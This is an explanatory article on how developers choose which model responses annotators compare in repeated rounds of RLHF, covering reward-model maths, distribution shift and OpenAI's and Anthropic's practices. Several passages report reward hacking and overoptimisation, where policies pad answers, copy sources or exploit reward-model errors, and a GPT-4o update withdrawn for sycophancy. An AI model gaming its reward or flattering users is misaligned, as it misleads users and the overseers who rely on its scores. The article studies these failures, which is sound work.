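# Choosing which model responses annotators compare in repeated rounds of preference training

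## How repeated rounds of preference annotation work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. They use RLHF for qualities such as clarity or tone, which nobody can reduce to a formula but most people recognise when they compare two examples.

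Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The policy changes during training, so if developers collect all their labels at the start, they soon have labels for responses the policy no longer writes. Developers therefore usually work in rounds. In each round, they sample responses, have annotators label them, refit the reward model, and retrain the policy, then start the next round with the changed policy. Each round, they must choose which version or versions of the policy write the responses that annotators compare, and the reward model learns only from those responses.

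### One round, from prompt to new policy

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, set out the loop in a form general enough to cover most practice. With the training steps filled in, it runs like this:

1. The developer draws a prompt from a pool that resembles what users will ask.
2. The response sampler, the rule that decides which models answer and with which settings, produces two responses.
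3. An annotator picks one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is (an early one at Anthropic had eight grades and no tie), but reward model training normally keeps only the direction.
4. The developer adds the new labels to the old ones and refits the reward model, typically a copy of a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart.
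6. The retrained policy, or a pair of policies built from it, becomes the response sampler for the next round.

Dong and colleagues could not afford human annotators, so they used a reward model trained on public datasets to label the pairs. They also replaced the reinforcement learning in step 5 with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Neither change removes the need to choose which models write the responses in each pair.

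Most of the designer's choices are in step 2. The designer can sample responses from the newest policy alone, from several snapshots (versions saved at different points in training), or from outside models. The two responses in a pair can come from one model (a same-model pair) or from two (a cross-model pair). Besides providing training data, cross-model pairs can show whether the new version beats the old one, based on its win rate, the share of these pairs it wins.

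The designer also chooses how many responses to draw per prompt, with a minimum of two. They can draw more and show annotators only a selection, such as the highest-scoring of n draws (best-of-n sampling) or, as Google DeepMind later did, the pairs about which the reward model is least certain. Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words, affects how much two responses from the same model differ. The last decision, in step 4, is whether to keep labels from earlier rounds in the training set and how much weight to give them.

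### What one comparison can teach

The standard reward model uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each response has a score r, and the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, points out that nothing else matters: adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which comes to minimising, over all pairs,

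loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model already scored the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it scored the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and the correction to the score gap is about seven times as strong.

A designer would like to know how much a pair will teach before paying for the label. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, took the answer from the statistics of experimental design. Suppose the reward is linear, so that r(y) = w·φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of numbers describing the response (its length, say, or its count of correct facts) and w holds the weights that training must find. Write d = φ(A) − φ(B) for the feature difference and p = σ(w·d) for the chance that A wins. Differentiating the log-probability of the label once with respect to w gives (h − p)d, where h is 1 if A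 won and 0 otherwise. Differentiating again gives −p(1−p) d dᵀ, whichever response won. The information in a set of pairs is therefore the sum

I = Σ p(1−p) d dᵀ.

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. With many labels, its inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so more information in a direction means less error in that direction.

The factor p(1−p) shrinks quickly as the gap grows. The last column below gives an example where the two responses differ in a single feature of weight 1, so the feature difference equals the gap.

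| Reward gap | p | p(1−p) | p(1−p) × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.28 |

At a gap of 4, the factor p(1−p) has fallen to about a fourteenth of its maximum, because almost every annotator would give the same answer. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a newcomer, from which a spectator learns little about either player. Two near-identical responses are uninformative for a different reason. Annotators choose between them almost at random, so p(1−p) is near its maximum, but the responses barely differ in any feature. This makes d and the product close to zero, and the label provides almost no information about the features.

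In the one-feature case, the best gap lies in between, at about 2.4. Real responses differ in many features at once, and the best pairs are those in which each answer has a large advantage that the other roughly cancels, such as when one is more accurate and the other much clearer. Such a pair has a gap near zero and a large d. On this account, a sampler that produces varied responses of similar quality is more useful than one that produces near-copies or responses of very different quality.

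The formula assumes a linear reward model, but neural reward models are not linear. Shen and colleagues therefore apply it to the last layer, which is linear. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives the general version, in which the same p(1−p) multiplies the difference between the two responses' reward gradients. Nobody knows p in advance, so to choose pairs the designer has to use the current reward model's estimate, which is least reliable on the kinds of response the model has not yet seen.

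A deeper objection concerns the annotators. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) separates pairs that are hard because the responses are equally good from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Both produce labels near 50–50, so the Bradley–Terry formula assigns both a small reward gap. Xing multiplies the true gap by an attention factor for each pair and shows that, when attention is low, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows with the inverse square of that factor, so halving it quadruples the labels needed. A pair can therefore have the maximum p(1−p) while each label provides almost no information about which response is better.

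Uneven attention can even put responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a majority of annotators picks the better response in every pairing. Yet the fitted scores rank the middle response first, because annotators see its advantage over the worst one far more clearly than any other difference. The example requires a tenfold difference in attention between pairs, so it shows that such an error is possible, not how likely it is. Xing did find cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) beyond sampling noise in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and no single score per response can reproduce a cycle. Uneven attention would explain them, but so might differences in what voters want. Where the formula fits badly, the learned scores depend on which pairs annotators saw, and therefore on the choice of sampler.

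### Why old labels stop fitting

Suppose annotators compare answers to questions about household repairs. In round 1 the starting model writes short answers, and whenever one answer is 100 words longer than another, the extra words contain one more correct step. Annotators prefer the longer answer by 2 points. The labels don't show how to divide those 2 points between length and correctness, because the two always increase together. Suppose the reward model assigns 1 point to each.

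Training now rewards the policy for 100 extra words whether or not they add anything useful, and filler is easier to write than a correct step. The new policy therefore restates the question, adds warnings and closes with a summary. Its scores rise by 2 points for 200 words of padding that annotators would dislike.

More labels on the old model's answers would make the estimate of the 2-point total more precise, but the split between length and correctness would remain arbitrary. (In the formula above, every d points the same way, so the information about length minus correctness is zero.) Annotators can correct the error only when they see padded answers. In round 2, they compare two answers from the new policy that have the same steps, but one is 100 words longer, and they pick the shorter one. Suppose these new labels show that length is worth −0.5. The two weights must still add up to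 2 to fit the round 1 labels, so correctness must be worth 2.5.

Distribution shift is the mismatch between the responses a reward model learned from and those it later scores. This mismatch can be very large. Dong and colleagues, citing Anthropic's measurements from 2022, report that a response was on average more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting one.

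*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that a reward model can lose accuracy as the policy changes, even with unlimited labels on the old policy's responses. The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, so training can only produce the best approximation on the responses provided. The best approximation on the old policy's responses generally differs from the best one on the new policy's, and adding more old labels does not remove the difference. In a small demonstration that used a two-dimensional choice instead of text, the reward model was accurate around the starting policy but became less accurate as the policy moved, and true reward rose at first and then declined.

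One solution is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses, but Ackermann and colleagues set this aside as slow and expensive. They instead reweighted the old pairs, giving more influence to those the new policy would be more likely to write. For a one-billion-parameter summarisation model, judged by a larger reward model instead of humans, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% under standard training to 73.6%. It is less clear how much of that gain comes from reweighting. In a separate comparison on a single run, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but updating the reference model to the latest policy, with no change to the reward model, reached 67.5%. The weights also differed little from one another, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which brings even enormous ratios close to 1. And reweighting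 can only change how much the old model's answers count, so in the repair example it would have no padded answers to give weight to.

Once a policy has drifted towards responses that the reward model misjudges, further training can keep raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. This is called overoptimisation, and a common symptom is long, confident answers that are unhelpful. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward does not measure quality accurately. Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

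Problems caused by preference training can be hard to detect during the run. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update three days later because it agreed with nearly anything users said. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. The episode shows that a rising score doesn't guarantee a better model, though it doesn't show that choosing different response pairs would have prevented the problem.

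The penalty in step 5 is the other defence. It keeps the policy close to the reference model, where the reward model has enough training data to be reliable, but it also slows improvement. Fresh labels shift this reliable region as the policy changes, so a developer who collects them often can let the policy change more overall while keeping the change within each round small.

### What "on-policy" means

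Labels on the current model's own responses are called on-policy data, a term with two easily confused meanings. The strict meaning, used in reinforcement learning, requires the data for an update to come from the policy exactly as it stands at that update. Human annotation almost never meets this standard, because people take days to label a batch. Even if training pauses until they finish, the labels stop being on-policy after the first training step. Lambert describes a looser usage, common in preference work, in which data counts as on-policy if it comes from the current family of models. Responses from last week's snapshot qualify, and those from a sibling model trained on a slightly different data mixture may too. This usage assumes that closely related models phrase things similarly and make similar mistakes, so labels on one model's responses are also useful for training another.

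How far preference labels carry over to a new policy is less settled than the common advice suggests. Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented", and the study he cites for it, *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2025), tested something else. Malik and colleagues trained one starting policy against 17 reward models. Reward models of decent quality or better raised the policy's average over nine tasks from 54.1 to around 60, unless they were built on a different base model from the policy's or trained on a different set of prompts. In those cases performance dropped significantly, even with reward models that scored at the top of the benchmark. This is good evidence for matching the reward model's base model and prompts to the policy's. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of which model wrote the labelled responses, so it doesn't show how recent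 those responses need to be.

### Vendors, schedules and secrecy

Public evidence on these choices is thin because laboratories publish little about how they collect preferences. Lambert calls collection "one of the most opaque pieces of the pipeline" and writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of the methods behind it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest. Data stays private partly because leading laboratories still treat it as an advantage over competitors, and partly because default contract terms often forbid buyers to release the data they bought. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, laboratories normally don't release their instructions to annotators, and OpenAI later took down the set it had published in 2022.

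*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, including about human-made training data and the instructions given to data workers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and newly added companies account for some of the fall, but most developers scored in both years also received lower scores in 2025. Training data was among the areas where developers disclosed least.

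Lambert, who has commissioned human-written data at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, gives the fullest public description of how buying preference data works. It is one practitioner's account, and he warns that larger deals vary widely. A typical contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery each week. Buyers use the early batches to calibrate the task and throw much of them out. Teams hope to see the data visibly improve the model by week four or five.

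That schedule limits the design, apart from any concerns about information or distribution shift. With six weekly deliveries, a retrained model can take over as the response sampler at most five times. To use all five chances, a team needs to refit the reward model, retrain the policy, check it and make it available to annotators within a week. Anthropic kept to a weekly schedule in 2022. A slower team either collects its next batch from a model it has already replaced internally, or keeps the old sampler for several batches and accepts that its labels will lag behind the policy.

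A laboratory that realises its next model would be a better source of responses often cannot simply postpone collection, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead and buyers must book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks in advance. Data that arrives before the training pipeline is ready becomes outdated. Lambert describes teams new to the work who reach the final weeks without a clear gain on their evaluations and must keep collecting comparisons from models they no longer trust.

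## OpenAI's first experiments, from queries during training to batches

The method developers now use on language models began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind trained software agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and an annotator usually needed three to five seconds to pick the clip in which better things happened. They fitted a reward model to these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, where a clip's score was the sum of the scores of its moments.

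### Labelling while the agent learned

This system ran three processes at the same time instead of working in rounds. The agent played and improved against the current reward model, a second process picked pairs of clips from its play and sent them to annotators, and a third kept refitting the reward model to their answers. The clips therefore always came from roughly the current version of the agent.

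The first 500 of the 5,500 labels for each Atari game, and the first quarter of those for each robot, were for the behaviour of an untrained agent acting at random. After that, the researchers asked for labels at a falling rate, which roughly halved each time the total training time doubled. This gave the agent a usable reward model early on and still left labels for the situations it would reach later. For the Atari games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight as the agent's behaviour changed.

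Christiano and colleagues also tried to choose informative pairs. They fitted three reward models, each to a different random resample of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent annotators those on which the three predictions varied most. On some tasks, this early form of selection by uncertainty produced a worse agent than picking pairs at random. They described the rule as a crude approximation and thought a better one would estimate how useful each annotator's answer would be.

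The result was clearer in a second test, where the researchers gathered all the labels at the start of training and the agents did poorly. A program that knew the true score supplied the labels in place of the annotators, so human error cannot explain the poor performance. In Pong, a table tennis game, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent had maximised that part. The researchers attributed this to distribution shift.

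The Pong result is strong evidence against collecting every label on an untrained agent's behavior, but Pong is a particularly bad case. An untrained Pong agent acts at random, so annotators seldom see good play. A pretrained language model already writes readable text, so labels on its first responses should remain useful for longer.

Labelling during training also made the results depend on when people worked. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and their instructions warned that the server might run out of clips. They labelled at uneven rates, which the researchers thought could concentrate labels in a narrow range of situations. One simulated robot, Hopper, progressed irregularly because a contractor did not follow the usual schedule.

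### Continuous labelling of text

Two years later an OpenAI team applied the same approach to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters in the version they used. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set it four tasks: continuing a passage from a novel in a cheerful style, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarising news articles, and summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit. Annotators saw four responses to each prompt instead of two and picked the best, so they had to read the prompt only once. The reward model assigned response b a probability of being picked equal to

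e^r(b) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4)),

which becomes the Bradley–Terry formula when there are only two responses. Each answer shows that one response beat three others, but leaves the order of those three unknown.

In the online version of the experiment, annotators labelled throughout training. With N labels available in total and N₀ of them collected before training, the number required by the time a fraction t of training was complete was

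N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − t)²).

By halfway through training, three quarters of the remaining labels were due. Training paused if the annotators fell behind, and the system tried to keep at least 1,000 queries waiting for them. The team fitted the reward model once before training and 19 more times at even intervals during it, each time starting afresh with every label collected so far. They saw no need to drop old labels, because human labels were too expensive to collect in large numbers. In the offline version, annotators labeled only the original model's responses.

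The timing made no visible difference for the two style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, annotators preferred the online model's continuations 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for description. But with 60,000 labels each for summarization, they preferred the online model's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The team suggested that style needs very few labels because a pretrained model already represents something like sentiment. Offline training seems to be safest when the policy has little to learn.

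The summarization results are less certain than their two similar percentages make them seem. Human labels were too expensive for the team to repeat the runs, and results varied a good deal between runs. On Reddit posts, the online model with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against the online model with 30,000, although doubling the data should not make a model worse. Random variation of that size could explain much of the online advantage, though it would have had to favor online training on both datasets.

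To track progress, Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed annotators two responses from the original model alongside two from the current policy. They used the answers to calculate the current policy's win rate and to train the reward model. Most of the other online labels compared responses from the current policy alone. These responses were often similar, and even the researchers agreed with each other on which of four to pick only about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired annotators about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

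### Why OpenAI moved to batches

The online system gave better summaries, but the team abandoned it, partly because of the software. Sampling, labelling, reward model training and policy training all ran as a single distributed program, so a bug in any part broke the whole. It was also hard to study one part of the system while the others kept changing. To debug an online run, the team often had to switch temporarily to offline training.

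Quality control suffered most. The labelling company, Scale AI, had to change its usual checks to return answers quickly. By the time it identified a careless annotator, some of that person's labels might already have trained the reward model. Scale also mixed in test questions with known answers, built from the original model's responses. At first, these looked just like the real questions, but as the policy changed, its new responses made the real questions distinguishable from the test questions, which weakened the checks on annotators.

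The online summarisation models mostly copied. Of the sentences in their summaries, 71% for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles were taken whole from the source. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some annotators checked mainly for copying because it is quick to check. Collecting labels on the newest responses didn't correct the problem, because annotators were rewarding copying.

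The team proposed a middle course for later work: separate rounds, with the reward model frozen while the policy trained. Labelling could then take as long as necessary, and researchers could work on one component at a time. The team cited a 2016 dialogue study by Jiwei Li and colleagues, which found in simulation that batched and online training performed about equally well, but had not run that comparison on its own tasks. Its offline experiment measured the harm from old labels but not the gain in quality expected from slower labelling, because the labels had been collected under the same fast-turnaround rules.

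### A mixture of sources for summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the batch plan to train models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They alternated between sending large batches to annotators and retraining on all labels collected so far. Because training didn't depend on immediate answers, they could make the task slower and more careful. Annotators first wrote down what they took each summary to mean without seeing the post, then compared the two summaries. They could ask researchers questions in a shared chat room and received regular feedback. Collecting about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours, or minutes per comparison, whereas a pair of Atari clips had needed only a few seconds.

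On a sample of pairs, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). In 2019, annotators had agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with one another, though the percentages are not directly comparable because those annotators chose among four responses. The improvement can't be attributed to batching alone, because the team also trained and supervised annotators much more closely.

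The summaries came from the current policy, earlier policies, models with only supervised training (which imitate human-written summaries), and the people who had written the Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues listed the sources of the labels behind four successive versions of the reward model. Grouped by type of pair, their counts add up as follows:

| Reward model | Model against human-written | Two from the same policy | From two different policies | Total |
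|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 5,404 | 5,386 | 0 | 10,790 |
| Version 2 | 21,033 | 16,732 | 4,149 | 41,914 |
| Version 3 | 23,689 | 16,732 | 6,724 | 47,145 |
| Version 4 | 28,242 | 26,831 | 9,636 | 64,709 |

The researchers wrote that they arrived at these numbers without a systematic plan for which policies to sample, choosing "what seemed best at the time". They expected that a simpler procedure would have worked too.

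The researchers explained why most batches included pairs that compared a summary from the supervised model with the human-written one. Annotators' standards can drift over a long project, and that drift could look like a change in the policies. Because both sources stayed the same, a change in how often each won would point to a change in the annotators. The rate stayed roughly constant. Other pairs included summaries from best-of-n sampling, with n between 8 and 512, which gave annotators a preview of what the reward model favoured without requiring a reinforcement learning run.

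In a separate experiment, the team trained policies against version 3 of the reward model with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the supervised model. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training led to overoptimisation, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to annotators' preferences. The reward model's training data helps explain why. The only reinforcement-trained policy in that data had a KL divergence of 1.8 from its starting model, and the most heavily selected best-of-n summaries had one of 3.2, while one policy in the experiment reached about 250.

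For version 4, OpenAI added 17,564 labels, about half of which compared two summaries from the same reinforcement-trained policy. Those policies had KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 from the starting policy. The final policy of the same size, trained against version 4, ended at 18.0, so annotators had already judged summaries from a policy that had moved about as far. Two policies equally far from the start may have moved in different directions and have different faults, but the new labels covered much more of the relevant range than the old ones.

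These labels were also hard to give, and people's judgements were least consistent on the pairs closest to what the policy now wrote. Even researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on two varied summaries from a single reinforcement-trained policy, compared with about 80% when one summary came from the supervised model and the other from a person.

Annotators preferred the finished 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The team had changed the model size, the labelling process and the sources of the summaries together, so the result does not show which mixture of sources is best.

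### Ranking four to nine responses

OpenAI collected more comparisons per prompt for InstructGPT, a series of GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The training set had about 33,000 prompts, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties. Annotators could mark responses of similar quality as tied, and the team dropped those pairs.

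The pairs from one ranking are far from independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows. Nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, whereas 36 separate choices could come out in about 69 billion ways. The pairs also share the same nine responses. In the linear reward model described earlier, each pair contributes information along its feature difference d, and the 36 differences span at most eight independent directions. Ranking nine responses therefore gives much less information than labelling 36 pairs from 36 prompts, though it saves annotators much reading.

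The correlation caused a problem in training. The team first shuffled all the pairs together as if they were unrelated. Each of nine responses then appeared in eight pairs scattered through the data, and the reward model trained on it up to eight times in what was nominally a single pass. It overfitted, doing worse on new comparisons. The solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together and average their losses:

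loss for one prompt = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)),

where the sum runs over the pairs in the ranking. The reward model now scored each response once and made one combined update per prompt. This stopped the overfitting, markedly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons and saved computation. As Lambert points out, the averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating, since a prompt with nine would otherwise count six times as much as one with four.

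Ouyang and colleagues noted that the rounds could continue indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The reward model was therefore trained mainly on responses from models that had not been optimised against it, and the team relied on the KL penalty to limit overoptimisation. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Old labels were evidently good enough for a large improvement, but the team did not train a version on newer ones, so it is unknown how much the older labels limited that improvement.

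Between 2017 and 2022, labelling during training became less practical. An Atari run took about a day and needed around five hours of labelling, which people could do while the agent trained. By 2020, reinforcement learning for the larger summarisation model took about 320 GPU-days, and a careful judgement took minutes. Collecting labels during training would have left expensive machines idle or made people rush their judgements. Batches avoided both problems, but the labels became out of date as the policy changed, until the next batch arrived.

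## Anthropic's weekly rounds with several model snapshots

OpenAI had moved to batches to give annotators time. Anthropic kept separate batches but made them short. For about five weeks, its researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy roughly once a week, starting from the same models each time and mixing the latest labels with the old ones. Annotators then compared responses from the new policies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls this iterated online training. "Online" is looser here than in OpenAI's 2019 experiment, where annotators labelled while a single policy trained.

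### Conversations and three tranches of data

Annotators held open-ended conversations with the models. At each turn they wrote a message and picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from the response they picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, annotators asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other task, red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. Nearly all the models had 52 billion parameters.

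The data fall into three tranches, according to which models wrote the responses:

| Tranche | Response sampler | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n | The starting model with best-of-n sampling (n usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained by reinforcement learning, replaced about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

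The starting model had no preference training. The researchers had used context distillation to train it to behave without a prompt as it did with one. The prompt consisted of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

For the second tranche, a reward model trained on the base data picked the responses from a larger set of samples. Annotators had to wait while the system generated and scored every sample. They complained, and Anthropic raised their pay. A policy trained by reinforcement learning needs only one sample per response, and in a rough comparison, Anthropic's last such policies were at least as good as best-of-64 sampling.

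The labels were noisy. Bai and colleagues chose their regular annotators for the quality of their writing, expecting good writers to be good judges, and didn't filter anyone by label quality. They later found that annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of pairs, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarisation project.

### The case for the best current policy

As a policy improves, it starts to write better responses than most of those in the reward model's training data. The researchers expected the reward model to be least reliable on these responses, and two tests supported this expectation.

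In the first, they looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold. The higher they set the threshold, the less often the reward model picked the response the annotator had picked. They gave three reasons: differences between good responses are subtler, the training data contained very few good responses, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, which makes it harder to tell which is better. New labels on good responses would directly address only the shortage of examples.

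In the second test, they split the comparisons from the first two tranches in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training reward model gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the training reward model. This test probably understates the problem because both halves came from the same models and annotators, so the two reward models could share errors that comparing their scores would not detect.

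Bai and colleagues concluded that the best available policy should generate the next batch of responses, because training pushes it towards high-scoring responses, which have the fewest labels. Annotators can then mark down any responses that the reward model overrates, such as the padded answers in the household-repair example.

Fresh labels mattered more at Anthropic because the other safeguard, the KL penalty, was weak. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty seldom reduced a policy's reward by more than 0.1, a gap that corresponds to a preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. Anthropic's researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary, whereas OpenAI had relied on it for InstructGPT.

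The final reward model, trained on all three tranches, scored best-of-n responses higher than base responses, and online responses highest. This is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because Anthropic had trained the online policies to score well on earlier versions of the same reward model. Their scores would have risen even if they had only learned to exploit its weaknesses.

The same final reward model matched annotators' choices on 74% of held-out pairs from the base tranche, 70% from the best-of-n tranche and 67% from the online tranche. Because the reward model was the same each time, the decline reflects differences between the sets of pairs. Annotators disagree more when two responses are close in quality, so even a perfect reward model can't predict every choice. If every pair in a set had the same true quality gap, a perfect model would match 74% of choices at a gap of 1.05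 points and 67% at a gap of 0.71. A modest narrowing of the typical gap could therefore explain the whole decline.

It could, but the figures don't prove it did. The online tranche was also the smallest, so the reward model may have had too few examples to judge such responses well. Measuring how often annotators agree on online pairs would help to separate the two explanations, but the agreement check covered only about 320 pairs, all from the first two tranches.

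### Several snapshots against narrowing

Sampling from the best policy has a drawback, because reinforcement learning tends to lower a policy's entropy, meaning that it concentrates probability on fewer responses. Anthropic's trained models were less than a tenth as likely as untrained ones to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word such as "father". In a related test of gender bias, the trained models behaved much like the starting model at a reduced temperature of about 0.6.

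*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) contains a formula that explains much of this. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and a share p of annotators prefers A. With a KL penalty of coefficient β, the policy that maximises the training objective gives them probabilities in the ratio

π(A) : π(B) = π_ref(A) × p^(1/β) : π_ref(B) × (1 − p)^(1/β),

where π_ref is the reference model. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, 60% of annotators prefer A, and β is 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1. The trained policy writes A 98% of the time, although four annotators in ten would have chosen B. Anthropic's β was a hundred times smaller, which makes the theoretical endpoint narrower still, though real training runs can stop well before they reach it.

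After training, annotators more often see two identical responses, which leaves them nothing to choose between. In this example, two samples from the reference model differ half the time, but two from the trained policy differ only about 3% of the time. When both samples are A, the reward model learns nothing from the comparison. Real responses are long and seldom identical, so the loss is less severe in practice, but they still vary in fewer features after training.

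Anthropic addressed this by having several models respond at once, including snapshots from different points in a training run, policies from different weekly rounds, and policies trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators saw both same-model and cross-model pairs. In the example above, pairing the trained policy with the reference model brings the share of differing pairs back to half. Same-model pairs from an older snapshot also help by adding kinds of response that the newest policy no longer writes.

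It is unclear how well this worked. Bai and colleagues called it a partial solution, wrote that it would "(perhaps)" improve diversity, and did not compare the variety of the data with and without the extra snapshots. The snapshots all descended from the same starting model, so they may have shared many habits. Bai and colleagues had used the best policy to get responses from the upper end of the quality range, and each response from an older, weaker snapshot replaced one of those.

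*DIVE* (2025) later reported that a model trained on its own responses also loses diversity, and that the loss accumulates from round to round. Its method samples more responses per question and picks training pairs from a pool that includes responses saved from all earlier rounds. Reusing saved responses avoids sampling them again. Anthropic instead kept older models running so they could respond to new messages in live conversations.

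### Elo scores from the same labels

Having several models in use also let Anthropic measure progress through win rates, and the same comparisons went into the reward model's training data.

To put many models on one scale, the researchers used Elo scores, a system designed for rating chess players. Take two models, A and B, that have won N_A and N_B comparisons against each other. If each has a single score r, the log-probability of that record is

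log P = −N_A log(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)) − N_B log(1 + e^(r_A − r_B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with one score for each model in place of one for each response. Adding up the expression over all pairs of models and finding the scores that maximise it gives every model a rating, including models that never met directly. Bai and colleagues gave two formulas for converting between units:

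win fraction = 1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400)), and Elo difference ≈ 174 × reward gap.

The first formula works only if Δ is the opponent's Elo score minus the model's own, which the researchers didn't specify. If the subtraction were reversed, the formula would predict that the better model loses most of its comparisons. The 174 comes from changing the base of the exponential. A later Anthropic paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), writes it as 400/log(10), which is 173.7 using the natural logarithm.

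Suppose annotators prefer a new snapshot to an old one in 640 of 1,000 comparisons. The win fraction is 0.64, and the Elo difference is 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100 points. Dividing by 174 gives a reward gap of 0.57. If the reward model is accurate, the new snapshot's responses should score about half a point higher.

Such ratings need many comparisons. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the 100-point lead has a standard error of about 11 points; with 100, it would be about 36. The real errors are larger because comparisons from the same conversation aren't fully independent. A follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), used the same procedure to rate 24 snapshots, with 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, a total not far short of the whole online tranche. A team that needs this many comparisons for evaluation has a strong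 reason to train on them as well, and Meta later built its collection around pairs that compared a new model with the previous one.

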